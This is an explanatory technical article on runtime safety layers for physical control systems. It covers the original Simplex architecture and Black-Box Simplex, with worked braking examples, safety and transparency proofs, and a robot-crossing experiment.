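# Runtime safety checks for controllers treated as black boxes

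## What a runtime safety layer does, and what the original Simplex design proves in advance

A runtime safety layer sits between a machine and its controller. It monitors the running machine, passes harmless commands on unchanged and replaces those that would make the machine unsafe. This practice is called runtime assurance. Engineers have built such layers for aircraft, cars, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots.

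The older way to make a machine safe is to prove in advance that its controller can do no harm. That works for a small controller with simple equations. It mostly fails for a neural network or for an optimiser that solves a new problem at every time step, and it cannot work for a human pilot. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says that autonomous systems often adopt a safety layer instead because AI components are hard to verify. A controller is opaque, or a black box, when its outputs can be observed but the safety argument doesn't rely on its internal workings. An engineer may therefore treat a program as a black box even if its source code is public.

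Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof about the layer gets no harder when the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They caution that the layer should increase confidence in a system whose controller already deserves some, not replace that confidence.

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control. Its state $x$ lists the quantities that determine what it can do next (for a car on a straight road, position and speed), and a command $u$ is what a controller sends to the actuators, such as a braking force. A model of the plant gives the next state from the present one, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)$, where $i$ counts time steps. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) defines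 the remaining parts of the classic design. The advanced controller carries out the mission and aims for high performance. The baseline controller is a backup meant to keep the plant safe. The decision module watches the state and chooses which controller commands the plant. Other authors call the two controllers "primary" and "backup", or "high-performance" and "high-assurance".

### Why it is not enough that the next state is admissible

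The simplest decision module would use the model to predict the next state and block any command that leads straight to a crash, but it could act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, meaning that it violates no safety constraint at that moment. But the crash is already certain, because to stop in two feet the car would have to decelerate at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity.

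How much earlier follows from school physics. A car that moves at speed $v$ and brakes with constant deceleration $a$ needs the time $v/a$ to stop. Its average speed on the way is $v/2$, so it covers the distance $v^2/2a$. With $d$ for the distance to the wall, the car can still stop in time exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Hard braking on a dry road gives a deceleration $a$ of roughly 8 metres per second squared, so a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop.

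The states that satisfy this inequality form an invariant set under full braking. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given control law. While the car brakes, $d$ and $v^2/2a$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so the margin $d - v^2/2a$ stays constant until the car stops, and a car that starts with a margin of three metres stops three metres from the wall.

A state is safe if it lies in an invariant set that contains only admissible states. Because the set is invariant under a given control law, it depends on the controller. If the baseline controller brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the required distance doubles and the safe set shrinks. No controller can stop this car in a shorter distance than full braking does, so the inequality describes the largest safe set that any controller could achieve, which control theorists call the viability kernel.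 For most machines nobody knows this set, and designers work with a smaller set inside it.

### The original Simplex architecture

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the design that most later work starts from. The design was meant for introducing new control software into a system while it was running, so the untrusted component was the software upgrade rather than an AI controller. The paper demonstrates the method on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

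Lui Sha, one of the four authors, generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, interprets it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the result keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha spells out his own example, sorting a list, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a verified but slow bubble sort and an unverified fast sort. A small verified program lets the fast sort rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast sort finishes, the verified program goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast sort exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast sort does, and Sha notes that a human could take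 the fast sort's place.

It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's decision module therefore checks only whether the state that results from the command still lies within the region where the simple controller can keep the plant stable. If so, the module accepts the command without knowing whether it is correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

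At each step, the decision module computes the state that the advanced controller's proposed command would lead to and tests whether that state lies in the baseline controller's invariant set. If it does, the plant receives the proposed command. Otherwise, it receives the baseline controller's command. Safety follows by induction: the plant starts inside the set, an approved command keeps it there by the test, and a baseline command keeps it there by invariance. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so the design treats that controller as a black box.

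Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall. The baseline controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the advanced controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The module checks the command every tenth of a second. The first command would bring the car to 20.2 metres per second at 27.99 metres from the wall, where it needs 25.50 metres to stop, so the module allows it. The next would bring the car to 20.4 metres per second at 25.96 metres, where it needs 26.01 metres to stop. The car would be five centimetres short, so the module rejects the command and switches to the baseline controller, which brakes while the car still has about two and a half metres to spare.

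Phan and colleagues describe a variant for a decision module that acts only once per decision period and cannot inspect each command in between. It uses the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at a given future time. The advanced controller stays in charge if every state reachable during the coming period is safe and every state reachable at its end lies in the recoverable region, from which the baseline controller can still guarantee safety. To work this out in advance, they assume the advanced controller might output any command, so the module will also override a controller that would have behaved well.

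Safety therefore depends entirely on the other components. Someone must prove offline that the baseline controller has an invariant set of admissible states, and that the decision module always switches before the plant leaves that set. Sha also requires the computer to prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the baseline controller or the decision module, and to always run the baseline controller on time.

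For a linear plant, one calculation delivers both the baseline controller and the switching rule. Let the plant obey $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, let the baseline controller be a linear feedback $u = Kx$, and let the admissible states satisfy constraints $c_j^\top x \le 1$. The designer looks for a function $V(x) = x^\top P x$, positive everywhere except at the origin, that decreases along every path the plant can take under the baseline controller. Such a $V$ is a Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy. Since $V$ only falls, the ellipsoid of states with $V(x) \le 1$ is invariant. The unknowns $K$ and $P$ multiply each other in the condition that $V$ falls, but with $Q = P^{-1}$ and $Y = KQ$ it becomes

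$$AQ + QA^\top + BY + Y^\top B^\top \prec 0,$$

where $\prec 0$ means that the matrix is negative definite. This is a linear matrix inequality, a type of condition that standard software solves efficiently. The further conditions $c_j^\top Q c_j \le 1$ keep the ellipsoid among the admissible states. The solution gives the controller, $K = YQ^{-1}$, and the decision module has only to test whether $x^\top P x \le 1$ at the next state.

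Hobbs and colleagues work through a small example of checking such a set. A mass has position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, both of which must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and the baseline controller applies the acceleration $-x_1 - x_2$. (This ignores limits on the available force, which complicate the case.) They take $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$. Its derivative along the motion is $\dot{V} = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative except when the mass is at rest in the centre. The ellipse $V \le 1$ also fits inside the permitted square, so it is a valid safe set. It covers about 69 per cent of the square but is not the largest safe set, so the decision module will sometimes override a harmless command.

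In the linear case, the sign of a single matrix determines whether $V$ falls at every point in the region. With nonlinear dynamics or constraints, $\dot{V}$ can have any shape, and the designer has to prove an inequality over infinitely many states without that shortcut. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) states that in such cases there is "no direct approach" to creating a trusted baseline controller and decision module, and attributes the original design's limited adoption to this.

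Partial remedies exist. If the dynamics are polynomial, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for a Lyapunov function by trying to write the relevant expressions as sums of squared terms, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, covers plants that mix continuous motion with jumps between modes. It finds the recoverable region with barrier certificates, which are functions whose zero level separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. Other methods divide the state space into a grid, which soon becomes too large to compute. With 100 points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. A designer can also approximate the plant as linear near a resting point and prove safety there, but the region may be so small that the advanced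 controller has hardly any room to work.

### Explicit and implicit safe sets

Everything so far assumes an explicit safe set, meaning one the designer can write down in advance, as with the stopping-distance formula or the ellipse. Alternatively, the decision module can test whether a state is safe by using the model to simulate the backup manoeuvre step by step from that state. The state passes if every simulated state is admissible and the last one lies in a small invariant set that the designer already knows. The states that pass form an implicit safe set. Nobody has a formula for its boundary, but the module can test any single state when it needs to.

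The small set at the end turns a finite simulation into a guarantee for all time. Engineers can often find such a set from ordinary knowledge of the machine. For example, a parked car stays parked, and a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, can circle in a clear area indefinitely. For a spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues use orbits that keep it away from the other craft without thrust.

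With an explicit set, the online test evaluates a single function, but the designer must first compute the set offline. That computation may be intractable for a plant with many state variables, or may yield a set far smaller than necessary, and it has to be repeated if an obstacle moves or the model changes. The implicit test adapts to such changes through the simulation's inputs, but it needs enough computing power on board to finish a simulation at every step. It also depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which tends to degrade as the manoeuvre gets longer. Because the simulation checks only separate instants, it can miss a brief violation between two of them unless the designer adds a buffer. The two methods work well together, since a larger known set at the end shortens the manoeuvre to simulate.

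The choice between the explicit and implicit tests makes little difference on a simple problem. Hobbs and colleagues ran both on a vehicle that accelerates towards a wall, and the results were almost identical. The implicit test is worth the extra computation on plants for which nobody can compute a good explicit set.

It also weakens the case for proving anything about the baseline controller, since the decision module now checks each manoeuvre itself. When the module rejects a command, though, it still relies on the baseline controller to carry out the manoeuvre that passed the test one step earlier. A fixed braking rule will do so, but an unpredictable controller might produce a different manoeuvre the second time. Mehmood and colleagues solve this problem by storing the last manoeuvre that passed, as the next section describes.

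### Filters that adjust a command

Switching between two controllers is abrupt. In the car example above, one step of braking leaves the margin unchanged but slows the car, so the next request to accelerate uses less of the margin and passes the check by five centimetres. The request after that fails again. The car would lurch between accelerator and full brake, which engineers call chatter. One way to prevent this is to keep the baseline controller in charge until a separate release condition is met.

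A safety filter changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching controllers. It usually relies on a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and a rule that limits how fast $h$ may fall: $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far inside the set $h$ can fall quickly, but at the boundary it cannot fall at all, so the plant stays inside. The filter picks the command closest to the proposal that obeys the rule, which for many plants is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. For the car, $h = d - v^2/2a$ and $\alpha(h) = h$ (per second) limit the acceleration to at most $-a + ah/v$. At 20 metres per second and 35 metres from the wall, ten metres more than the stopping distance, the filter requires braking at 4 metres per second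 squared, half the maximum, and the required braking rises to the maximum as the margin runs out. The intervention is gentler than a switch but begins earlier. Finding $h$ is as hard as finding an explicit safe set, because $h$ describes that set, but implicit versions derive the limits from simulated backup manoeuvres.

### Which part is opaque

"Black box" can refer to the main controller, the backup controller or the plant, and the safety argument differs for each. The original Simplex design already handles an opaque main controller. But it relies on an offline proof that is lost if the backup controller is opaque, for example if it is a neural network trained to avoid collisions. Hobbs and colleagues describe one approach that verifies the backup controller extensively and another that assumes nothing about it and checks its manoeuvres at runtime. They hold that both can give formal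 guarantees.

The plant is the hardest part to treat as a black box, because every test in this section relies on predicting what the plant will do. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can make the original design fail even when all the trusted software works. Their example is a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. Damage to the wheels increases friction, and the safe set computed for the intact cart may no longer be valid. They add a monitor that estimates how far the real motion departs from the model. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, or the state is about to leave the safe set, the decision module switches to a backup controller built to tolerate such departures.

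Wang and colleagues' *RSimplex* still assumes some knowledge of the plant. It requires known limits on the size of the unmodelled effects and a minimum time between failures, and it excludes sensor and actuator failures. Mehmood and colleagues require an accurate model, and defend this by noting that traditional offline control theory requires one too. That is a fair answer to the objection that runtime checking introduces a new assumption, but it doesn't show that the model of a particular machine is accurate. If the model is wrong, the decision module can approve a fatal command even when its calculations are correct.

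## Black-Box Simplex: checking a complete backup plan at every step

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture keeps the two controllers and the decision module of the original design but does not require a proof that the baseline controller is safe. The decision module always holds one complete backup plan that has already passed a safety check. It lets the advanced controller's next command through only if that command begins a new plan that also passes the check. Otherwise, the plant follows the old plan.

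Mehmood and colleagues developed the architecture in 2021. An early version, *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), explains the motive. Several planning methods work well in practice but are hard to prove correct, so engineers could not use them as baseline controllers. Among them are neural networks and model-predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan the next stretch of motion. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, later extended the theory to groups of vehicles. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under software control.)

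### The parts and the five-step cycle

The plant model has one more term than before:

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i).$$

The new term $w_i$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. It can take any value in a set $W$ that the designer specifies, and a deterministic plant has no such term. The model also includes any low-level controller that turns a command such as "accelerate at 1 metre per second squared" into motor currents. The safety argument depends on that controller working correctly.

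The advanced controller is a function $ac(x) = z$ that returns a single command. This command goes first to the backup, now called the lookahead baseline controller, instead of straight to the decision module as in the original design. The backup returns a list of $k$ commands, $lbc(x) = t$, whose first entry, $t[0]$, must be $z$. The remaining entries are a manoeuvre meant to bring the plant to safety after $z$. Sheikhi and colleagues keep the two controllers separate even when the advanced controller could plan whole sequences itself, so that one program can handle the mission and the other can handle backup plans.

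The decision module stores a command sequence $s$ and consists of two functions. One decides whether to replace the stored sequence with the proposed one:

$$\mathrm{dm_{update}}(x, s, t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the module accepts } t,\\ s & \text{if it rejects } t.\end{cases}$$

The other takes the next command off the stored sequence and sends it to the plant:

$$\mathrm{dm_{step}}(s) = \begin{cases} (s[0],\ s[1{:}]) & \text{if } s \text{ has more than one command},\\ (s[0],\ s) & \text{if only one command is left}.\end{cases}$$

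The notation $s[1{:}]$ means the list without its first entry. When only one command remains, the module repeats it indefinitely. The module never generates its own plans.

Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, $z_i = ac(x_i)$.
2. The lookahead baseline controller extends it into a sequence, $t_i = lbc(x_i)$, with $t_i[0] = z_i$.
3. The decision module checks the sequence and keeps either the new one or the old one, $s'_i = \mathrm{dm_{update}}(x_i, s_i, t_i)$.
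4. It takes the next command from whichever sequence it kept, $(u_i, s_{i+1}) = \mathrm{dm_{step}}(s'_i)$.
5. The plant moves to its next state, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$.

The advanced controller's command can therefore reach the plant only as the first entry of an accepted plan. The rest of that plan stays in memory as the backup for the next cycle.

A finite sequence of commands is permanently safe from a state $x_i$ if every state from $x_i$ onwards is admissible, under every disturbance in $W$, when the plant carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. A command is recoverable if a permanently safe sequence still exists after it. A decision module is correct if it accepts only permanently safe sequences. Correctness alone does not make a module useful, since a module that rejects every proposal is correct. A module is optimal if it accepts every permanently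 safe sequence and no others.

### A car approaching a wall

Take a car on a straight road with a wall at 100 metres. The time step is one second, and full braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second at each step. The position $p$ advances by the speed $v$ at the start of the step:

$$p_{i+1} = p_i + v_i, \qquad v_{i+1} = \max(0,\ v_i + u_i).$$

The command is $u = 0$ to hold the speed or $u = -5$ to brake, and a state is admissible if $p \le 100$. The advanced controller always proposes to hold the speed. The lookahead baseline controller follows this command with full braking until the car stops. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it if the car stops at or before 100 metres. This test covers all future time because a stopped car stays where it is if it keeps braking.

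The car starts at 20 metres, moving at 20 metres per second. The designer supplies the initial stored sequence, which brakes at once and would stop the car at 70 metres. The first proposal is to hold the speed for one second and then brake, which would take the car through 40, 60, 75 and 85 metres and stop it at 90. The module accepts the proposal, the car holds its speed for one second, and the braking part of the plan stays stored.

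At 40 metres the car still moves at 20 metres per second. The same proposal would now take it through 60, 80 and 95 metres to 105, past the wall. The module rejects it and carries out the first command of the stored braking plan. The run continues like this:

| Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Where "hold once, then brake" would stop (m) | Decision | Command to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 90 | accept | hold |
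| 40 | 20 | 110 | reject | brake (stored plan) |
| 60 | 15 | 105 | reject | brake (stored plan) |
| 75 | 10 | 100 | accept | hold |
| 85 | 10 | 110 | reject | brake (stored plan) |
| 95 | 5 | 105 | reject | brake (stored plan) |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | accept | hold |

(A stopping point beyond 100 metres is where the car would stop if the wall were not there.)

At 75 metres, the advanced controller regains control after two rejections. This reverse switching needs no separate rule because the module checks each proposal from the current state, regardless of earlier rejections.

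Suppose the backup has a fault and brakes too briefly. From the starting position it proposes to hold, brake twice and then coast. The four commands take the car through 40, 60 and 75 metres to 85, all admissible positions. But the car is still moving at 10 metres per second when the list ends, and the last command, to coast, repeats forever. Two seconds later the car would be at 105 metres. The module rejects the plan because the car never comes to rest, and the initial braking plan runs instead. If the fault recurs every time, the module rejects the backup's plan again at 40 metres. One braking step later the car is at 55 metres and moving at 10 metres per second. Two braking steps are now enough to stop it, so the same plan would bring it to rest at 80 metres, and the module accepts it. The car loses some speed because of the fault but doesn't crash.

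### Why the plant stays safe

The safety theorem holds for any advanced controller and any lookahead baseline controller. If a correct decision module starts with a stored sequence $s_0$ that is permanently safe from the initial state $x_0$, it keeps the plant in admissible states at every step.

The proof shows by induction that the stored sequence $s_i$ is permanently safe from $x_i$ at every step $i$. The theorem assumes this for $i = 0$. If it holds at step $i$, $\mathrm{dm_{update}}$ either keeps $s_i$ or replaces it with $t_i$, and a correct module makes the replacement only if $t_i$ is permanently safe from $x_i$. Either way, the resulting sequence $s'_i$ is permanently safe from $x_i$.

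Next, $\mathrm{dm_{step}}$ sends the first command of $s'_i$ to the plant, which moves to $x_{i+1}$. The rest of the sequence, $s_{i+1}$, is permanently safe from there. Otherwise, some future disturbances could drive the plant from $x_{i+1}$ into an inadmissible state. The same disturbances, preceded by $w_i$, could then have done so from $x_i$, and $s'_i$ would not have been permanently safe. By definition, a sequence is permanently safe only if the current state is also admissible, so every state the plant reaches is admissible.

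The argument doesn't depend on how either controller works, and would hold even if both produced random numbers. The baseline controller needn't give the same answer twice, because the module stores the manoeuvre it checked instead of requesting it again.

A stored list of commands cannot adjust to disturbances such as gusts while the plant carries it out, whereas a feedback controller corrects for them once it measures their effect. The range of possible states therefore tends to widen along the plan, and a long plan is less likely to pass the check. A trusted low-level controller can counteract some of this, for example by holding a requested speed against the wind.

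### When the advanced controller keeps full control

Since a module that rejects everything satisfies the safety theorem, Sheikhi and colleagues add a second theorem about transparency, the property that the safety layer leaves a well-behaved advanced controller in full control. It has three conditions:

- The advanced controller's command is recoverable in every state that the plant encounters.
- The lookahead baseline controller is optimal, which means that it always finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the advanced controller's command if one exists.
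- The decision module is optimal.

Under these conditions, the plant receives the advanced controller's command at every step. If a command is recoverable, at least one permanently safe sequence begins with it. An optimal baseline controller finds such a sequence, and an optimal module accepts it and sends its first command to the plant.

The car example shows what happens when each condition fails. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, holding the speed is not recoverable because even full braking afterwards comes too late, so no better backup could have helped the advanced controller. With the faulty backup at 20 metres, holding the speed was recoverable, and the module rejected it only because it lacked a good plan. A module that required the car to stop five metres short of the wall would still be correct, but it would not be optimal because it would reject the proposal at 75 metres.

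With disturbances, the proof of the transparency theorem works only if "recoverable" means that a single sequence is safe after every possible disturbance, not just that some safe sequence exists after each one. Suppose a gust may push a vehicle to the left or to the right on a narrow road. A safe sequence may exist after either gust, but one steers right and the other steers left, and a plan written before the gust cannot contain both. This does not affect the safety theorem.

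Few real systems will meet the two optimality conditions exactly, because finding a safe plan whenever one exists is hard and practical acceptance tests reject some harmless plans. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing unnecessary overrides, each of which comes from the backup's failure to find a plan or from an over-strict test.

The choice of plan affects which commands the check accepts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods, two of which simulate a plan that follows the main controller for a while and then switches to a backup. Model predictive shielding tries only one switching time, at the end of the next control interval, much like the plan in the car example. The other, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and picks the latest one that gives a valid plan. It can therefore accept a command that looks dangerous if the backup has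 to take over at once but is harmless if the main controller continues for a few seconds.

Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow corridor with a safe pocket at the side, while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through. Under model predictive shielding, the main controller was in charge for 55.3 per cent of the steps, and the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, the main controller was in charge for 87.5 per cent of the steps, and the robot reached its goal. The difference arose because, as the obstacle approached, model predictive shielding could often find only an immediate retreat, while gatekeeper also checked plans to go on and take refuge later. The percentages are averages over only five runs.

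A lookahead baseline controller could also propose such plans, since only the first command has to come from the advanced controller. But predicting several seconds of the advanced controller's behaviour means running it on simulated states, which is possible with a neural network but not with a human pilot. The one-command version needs only the command the advanced controller has just issued, so it works even with the most opaque controllers.

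### What moves from design time to runtime

Black-Box Simplex replaces the offline proof about the baseline controller with one initial safe sequence and a check of each new sequence. Sheikhi and colleagues expect the initial sequence to be much easier to supply than the proof, and it is often trivial for a machine that starts at rest.

| | Original Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the backup | safe from every state the advanced controller may reach | none |
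| Requirement at the start | a state inside the backup's invariant set | one permanently safe sequence from the initial state |
| Proof about the decision module | it switches before the plant leaves the set | every sequence that passes its test is permanently safe |
| Work in each cycle | test the next state against the set | simulate the whole proposed sequence or compute its reachable sets |
| Response to a failed test | run the backup controller | run the stored sequence |
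| Parts that must run on time | decision module and backup controller | decision module |

Someone still has to prove at design time that the acceptance test is sound, but that proof is about the plant and the test, so it stays valid when engineers replace either controller. For the car, the proof is that a stationary car remains stationary while braking.

Some designs fall between these two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes an autonomous car that computes its reachable set while driving and switches to a safety controller if the set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. This design makes the switching decision at runtime, but the car still depends on what the safety controller does after the switch.

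Earlier planners also kept a backup sequence. Sheikhi and colleagues cite work by Schouwenaars and others in the 2000s, in which a model-predictive controller had to end each plan in a safe invariant set so that the vehicle could continue with the previous plan if the optimiser failed at the next step. According to Sheikhi and colleagues, that work applied only to model-predictive control and did not formalise when to return from the stored plan. Black-Box Simplex accepts sequences from any source and decides when to return using the same test as for every other decision.

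Simplex designs still commonly rely on a verified safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, includes one in its Simplex loop. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, argue for doing more of the work in advance. They certify safe regions for several backup controllers at design time, then use the results at runtime to assemble a region that fits the current situation. On a ground robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. This is a strong alternative to Black-Box Simplex if an engineer can certify a backup with a large enough safe region. Black-Box Simplex is more attractive when nobody can certify the backup, or when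 the certified region would be so small that it would severely restrict the advanced controller.

### What a correct decision module has to get right

The safety theorem assumes that the decision module is correct, and most of what could go wrong in practice would make that assumption false. To be correct, the module needs an accurate plant model, the true state, valid bounds on the disturbances and a test that covers all future time.

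The model in the car example is deliberately simplified: it calculates the distance covered in each step from the car's speed at the start of that step. In the model, a car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, while continuous braking would take 40. Overestimating the distance is safe when the car is braking, but the model would underestimate the distance if the car accelerated.

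Real braking may also be weaker than the model predicts. Suppose a wet road limits the reduction in speed to 3 metres per second at each step. The car accepts the first proposal, reaches 40 metres at 20 metres per second and then follows its stored braking plan, which is the best one available. It passes through 60, 77 and 91 metres and hits the wall during the next step, which would have taken it to 102 metres.

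Disturbance bounds can cover this kind of error if they are wide enough. A designer could specify that each braking step removes between 4 and 5 metres per second. In the worst case, the first plan then stops the car at exactly 100 metres, so the module can still accept it. The module has to simulate the plan for the whole range of braking strengths, or for one that is provably the worst, which is why reachable sets are used for uncertain plants. The wet road lies outside the bounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The set $W$ is an assumption about the world that someone has to support with measurements.

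An error in the state has similar effects. The first accepted plan ends ten metres short of the wall, so it tolerates a position error of up to ten metres. The plan accepted at 75 metres ends exactly at the wall and tolerates none. To allow for sensor error, a module has to start its check from the set of all states compatible with the measurement, as in the robot experiments in the next section.

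The test must also cover all future time, although the module can simulate only a finite number of steps. As with an implicit safe set, the plan must therefore end in a state from which the system is already known to stay safe, such as a car stopped at the roadside or a group of aircraft flying in separate circles.

Sheikhi and colleagues also suggest a controller that is provably stable near a resting point. The baseline controller then only has to bring the plant into the region where that proof holds. The region may be small, but the plant can travel far outside it as long as it can get back.

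This last option goes slightly beyond the formal definition, in which the final command repeats. A command such as "keep circling" can repeat if a low-level controller turns it into rudder and aileron movements, but a fixed rudder position may not keep an aircraft circling. Sheikhi and colleagues mention that the definition could allow a whole block of commands to repeat, but don't develop this version.

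### Late checks, silent controllers and separate hardware

In the equations of the cycle, each decision takes no time. In a real machine, the check must finish before the next command is due, and a simulation or reachability computation may take too long. Sheikhi and colleagues limit the computing time. If the check hasn't finished by the limit, the module abandons it and uses the stored sequence, just as it would if it had rejected the proposal.

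A late check therefore doesn't endanger the plant. Suppose the first check in the car example runs out of time. The car brakes for one second and is then at 40 metres with a speed of 15 metres per second. The next proposal would stop it at 85 metres, so the advanced controller regains control if the check of that proposal finishes in time. If no check finishes after that, the car follows its stored plan to a standstill.

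Jäger and colleagues object that checking sequences at runtime risks timing violations on embedded computers. This is a valid concern for performance, because a plant whose checks are usually late spends most of its time on backup plans. Sheikhi and colleagues agree that their architecture doesn't suit such a system. Safety suffers only if the time limit itself fails and a slow check delays the stored command as well.

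Some reachability methods give tighter results when they have more computing time. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a program that computes a box containing every state a drone might reach. The program starts with a coarse time step, which produces a large box, and halves the step to get a tighter one if computing time remains. From the same starting states, the boxes of two drones indicated a possible collision with a limit of 1 millisecond but not with a limit of 50 milliseconds. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which uses the same kind of computation, includes a lemma that the computed set contains every trajectory the vehicle could take. So if the model is right, giving a decision module less computing time leads to more rejections but not to unsafe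 acceptances.

Phillips and colleagues tested their method outdoors on eight drones, each carrying a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer. Their program did the kind of checking that a Black-Box Simplex module would need, though it was not one itself. An early version in Python was too slow. The final version took about 500 to 520 milliseconds to verify the next four seconds of flight, including 300 to 500 milliseconds to broadcast the boxes to the other drones. A single vehicle would not have to wait for broadcasts, but in a swarm a faster processor would save little time.

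A controller may also return nothing, for example because it is stuck in an infinite loop. Sheikhi and colleagues again set a time limit, after which the decision module assumes a default command sequence. A correct module accepts that default only if it is permanently safe from the current state. Otherwise, the module continues with the stored plan.

These measures work only if the decision module keeps running. The stored plan advances by one command per cycle, and the proof assumes that the plant receives each command on time. If the module freezes for three seconds, the car keeps moving while the plan stays at the same command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes the same point about the original Simplex design, which protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. Its guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash stops the decision module or the safety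 controller.

Sheikhi and colleagues suggest running the opaque controllers on dedicated hardware so that they cannot crash an operating system shared with the decision module. They cite *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, in which Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) designed hardware and software together to cover faults in the operating system, middleware and microprocessor as well as in the control program. In Black-Box Simplex, the baseline controller can also be on the untrusted side, because the plant remains safe if that controller crashes. The trusted side must include the decision module, its stored list and the connections to the sensors and actuators.

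Separate computers add weight and cost. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, instead divided one chip into two isolated virtual machines. One ran a neural network under Linux, and the other ran the monitor, a simple safe controller and the motor control under a real-time operating system. They tested this design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checked whether the pendulum's state was still recoverable and whether a fresh message had arrived from the neural network, which let it detect when Linux missed a deadline.

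The full exchange with the neural network took up to 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 samples, almost the entire 4-millisecond control period. To save time, Nesti and colleagues skipped predicting the next state and tested only the current one. They acknowledge that a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts, although this never happened in their experiments. They could take this shortcut because the safe region they had computed offline was much smaller than the true one. Black-Box Simplex has no precomputed safe region, so its decision module must always predict where a command leads before allowing it.

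## Robots crossing a circle: runtime checks with sensor error and disturbances

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated traffic problem. Robots start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, and each has to reach the point directly opposite. The direct routes all meet in the centre, and any two robots must stay at least 1.7 apart (the paper gives no unit of length), so they cannot all drive straight across at once.

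Each robot is a point on a plane with position $p$ and velocity $v$, and its command is an acceleration $a$:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.3\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.3\,a_k.$$

The time step is 0.3 seconds. The speed stays below 2 and the acceleration below 1.5.

### Two controllers that plan by optimisation

Both controllers use model-predictive control. At every step, they use the plant model to find the list of future commands with the lowest predicted total cost. Such a controller normally carries out only the first command before it solves the problem again from the new state. In this experiment, one central optimiser plans ten steps ahead for all the robots. For seven robots it has to choose 140 numbers, because each robot needs two components of acceleration at each step.

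The advanced controller's cost at each step is

$$J_{ac} = \omega_s \sum_{i>j} \frac{1}{\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2} + \omega_t \sum_i \lVert p_i - r_i\rVert^2,$$

where $r_i$ is robot $i$'s target and $\omega_s$ and $\omega_t$ are weights. The first term rises steeply when two robots come close, so it acts like a repulsive force between them. The second pulls each robot towards its target. The baseline controller keeps the first term but replaces the second with $\omega_d \sum_i (1 - \cos\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction straight out from the centre. This term is zero for a robot driving outwards and largest for one driving inwards, so the baseline controller makes the robots leave the circle. Both controllers also pay a penalty for large accelerations.

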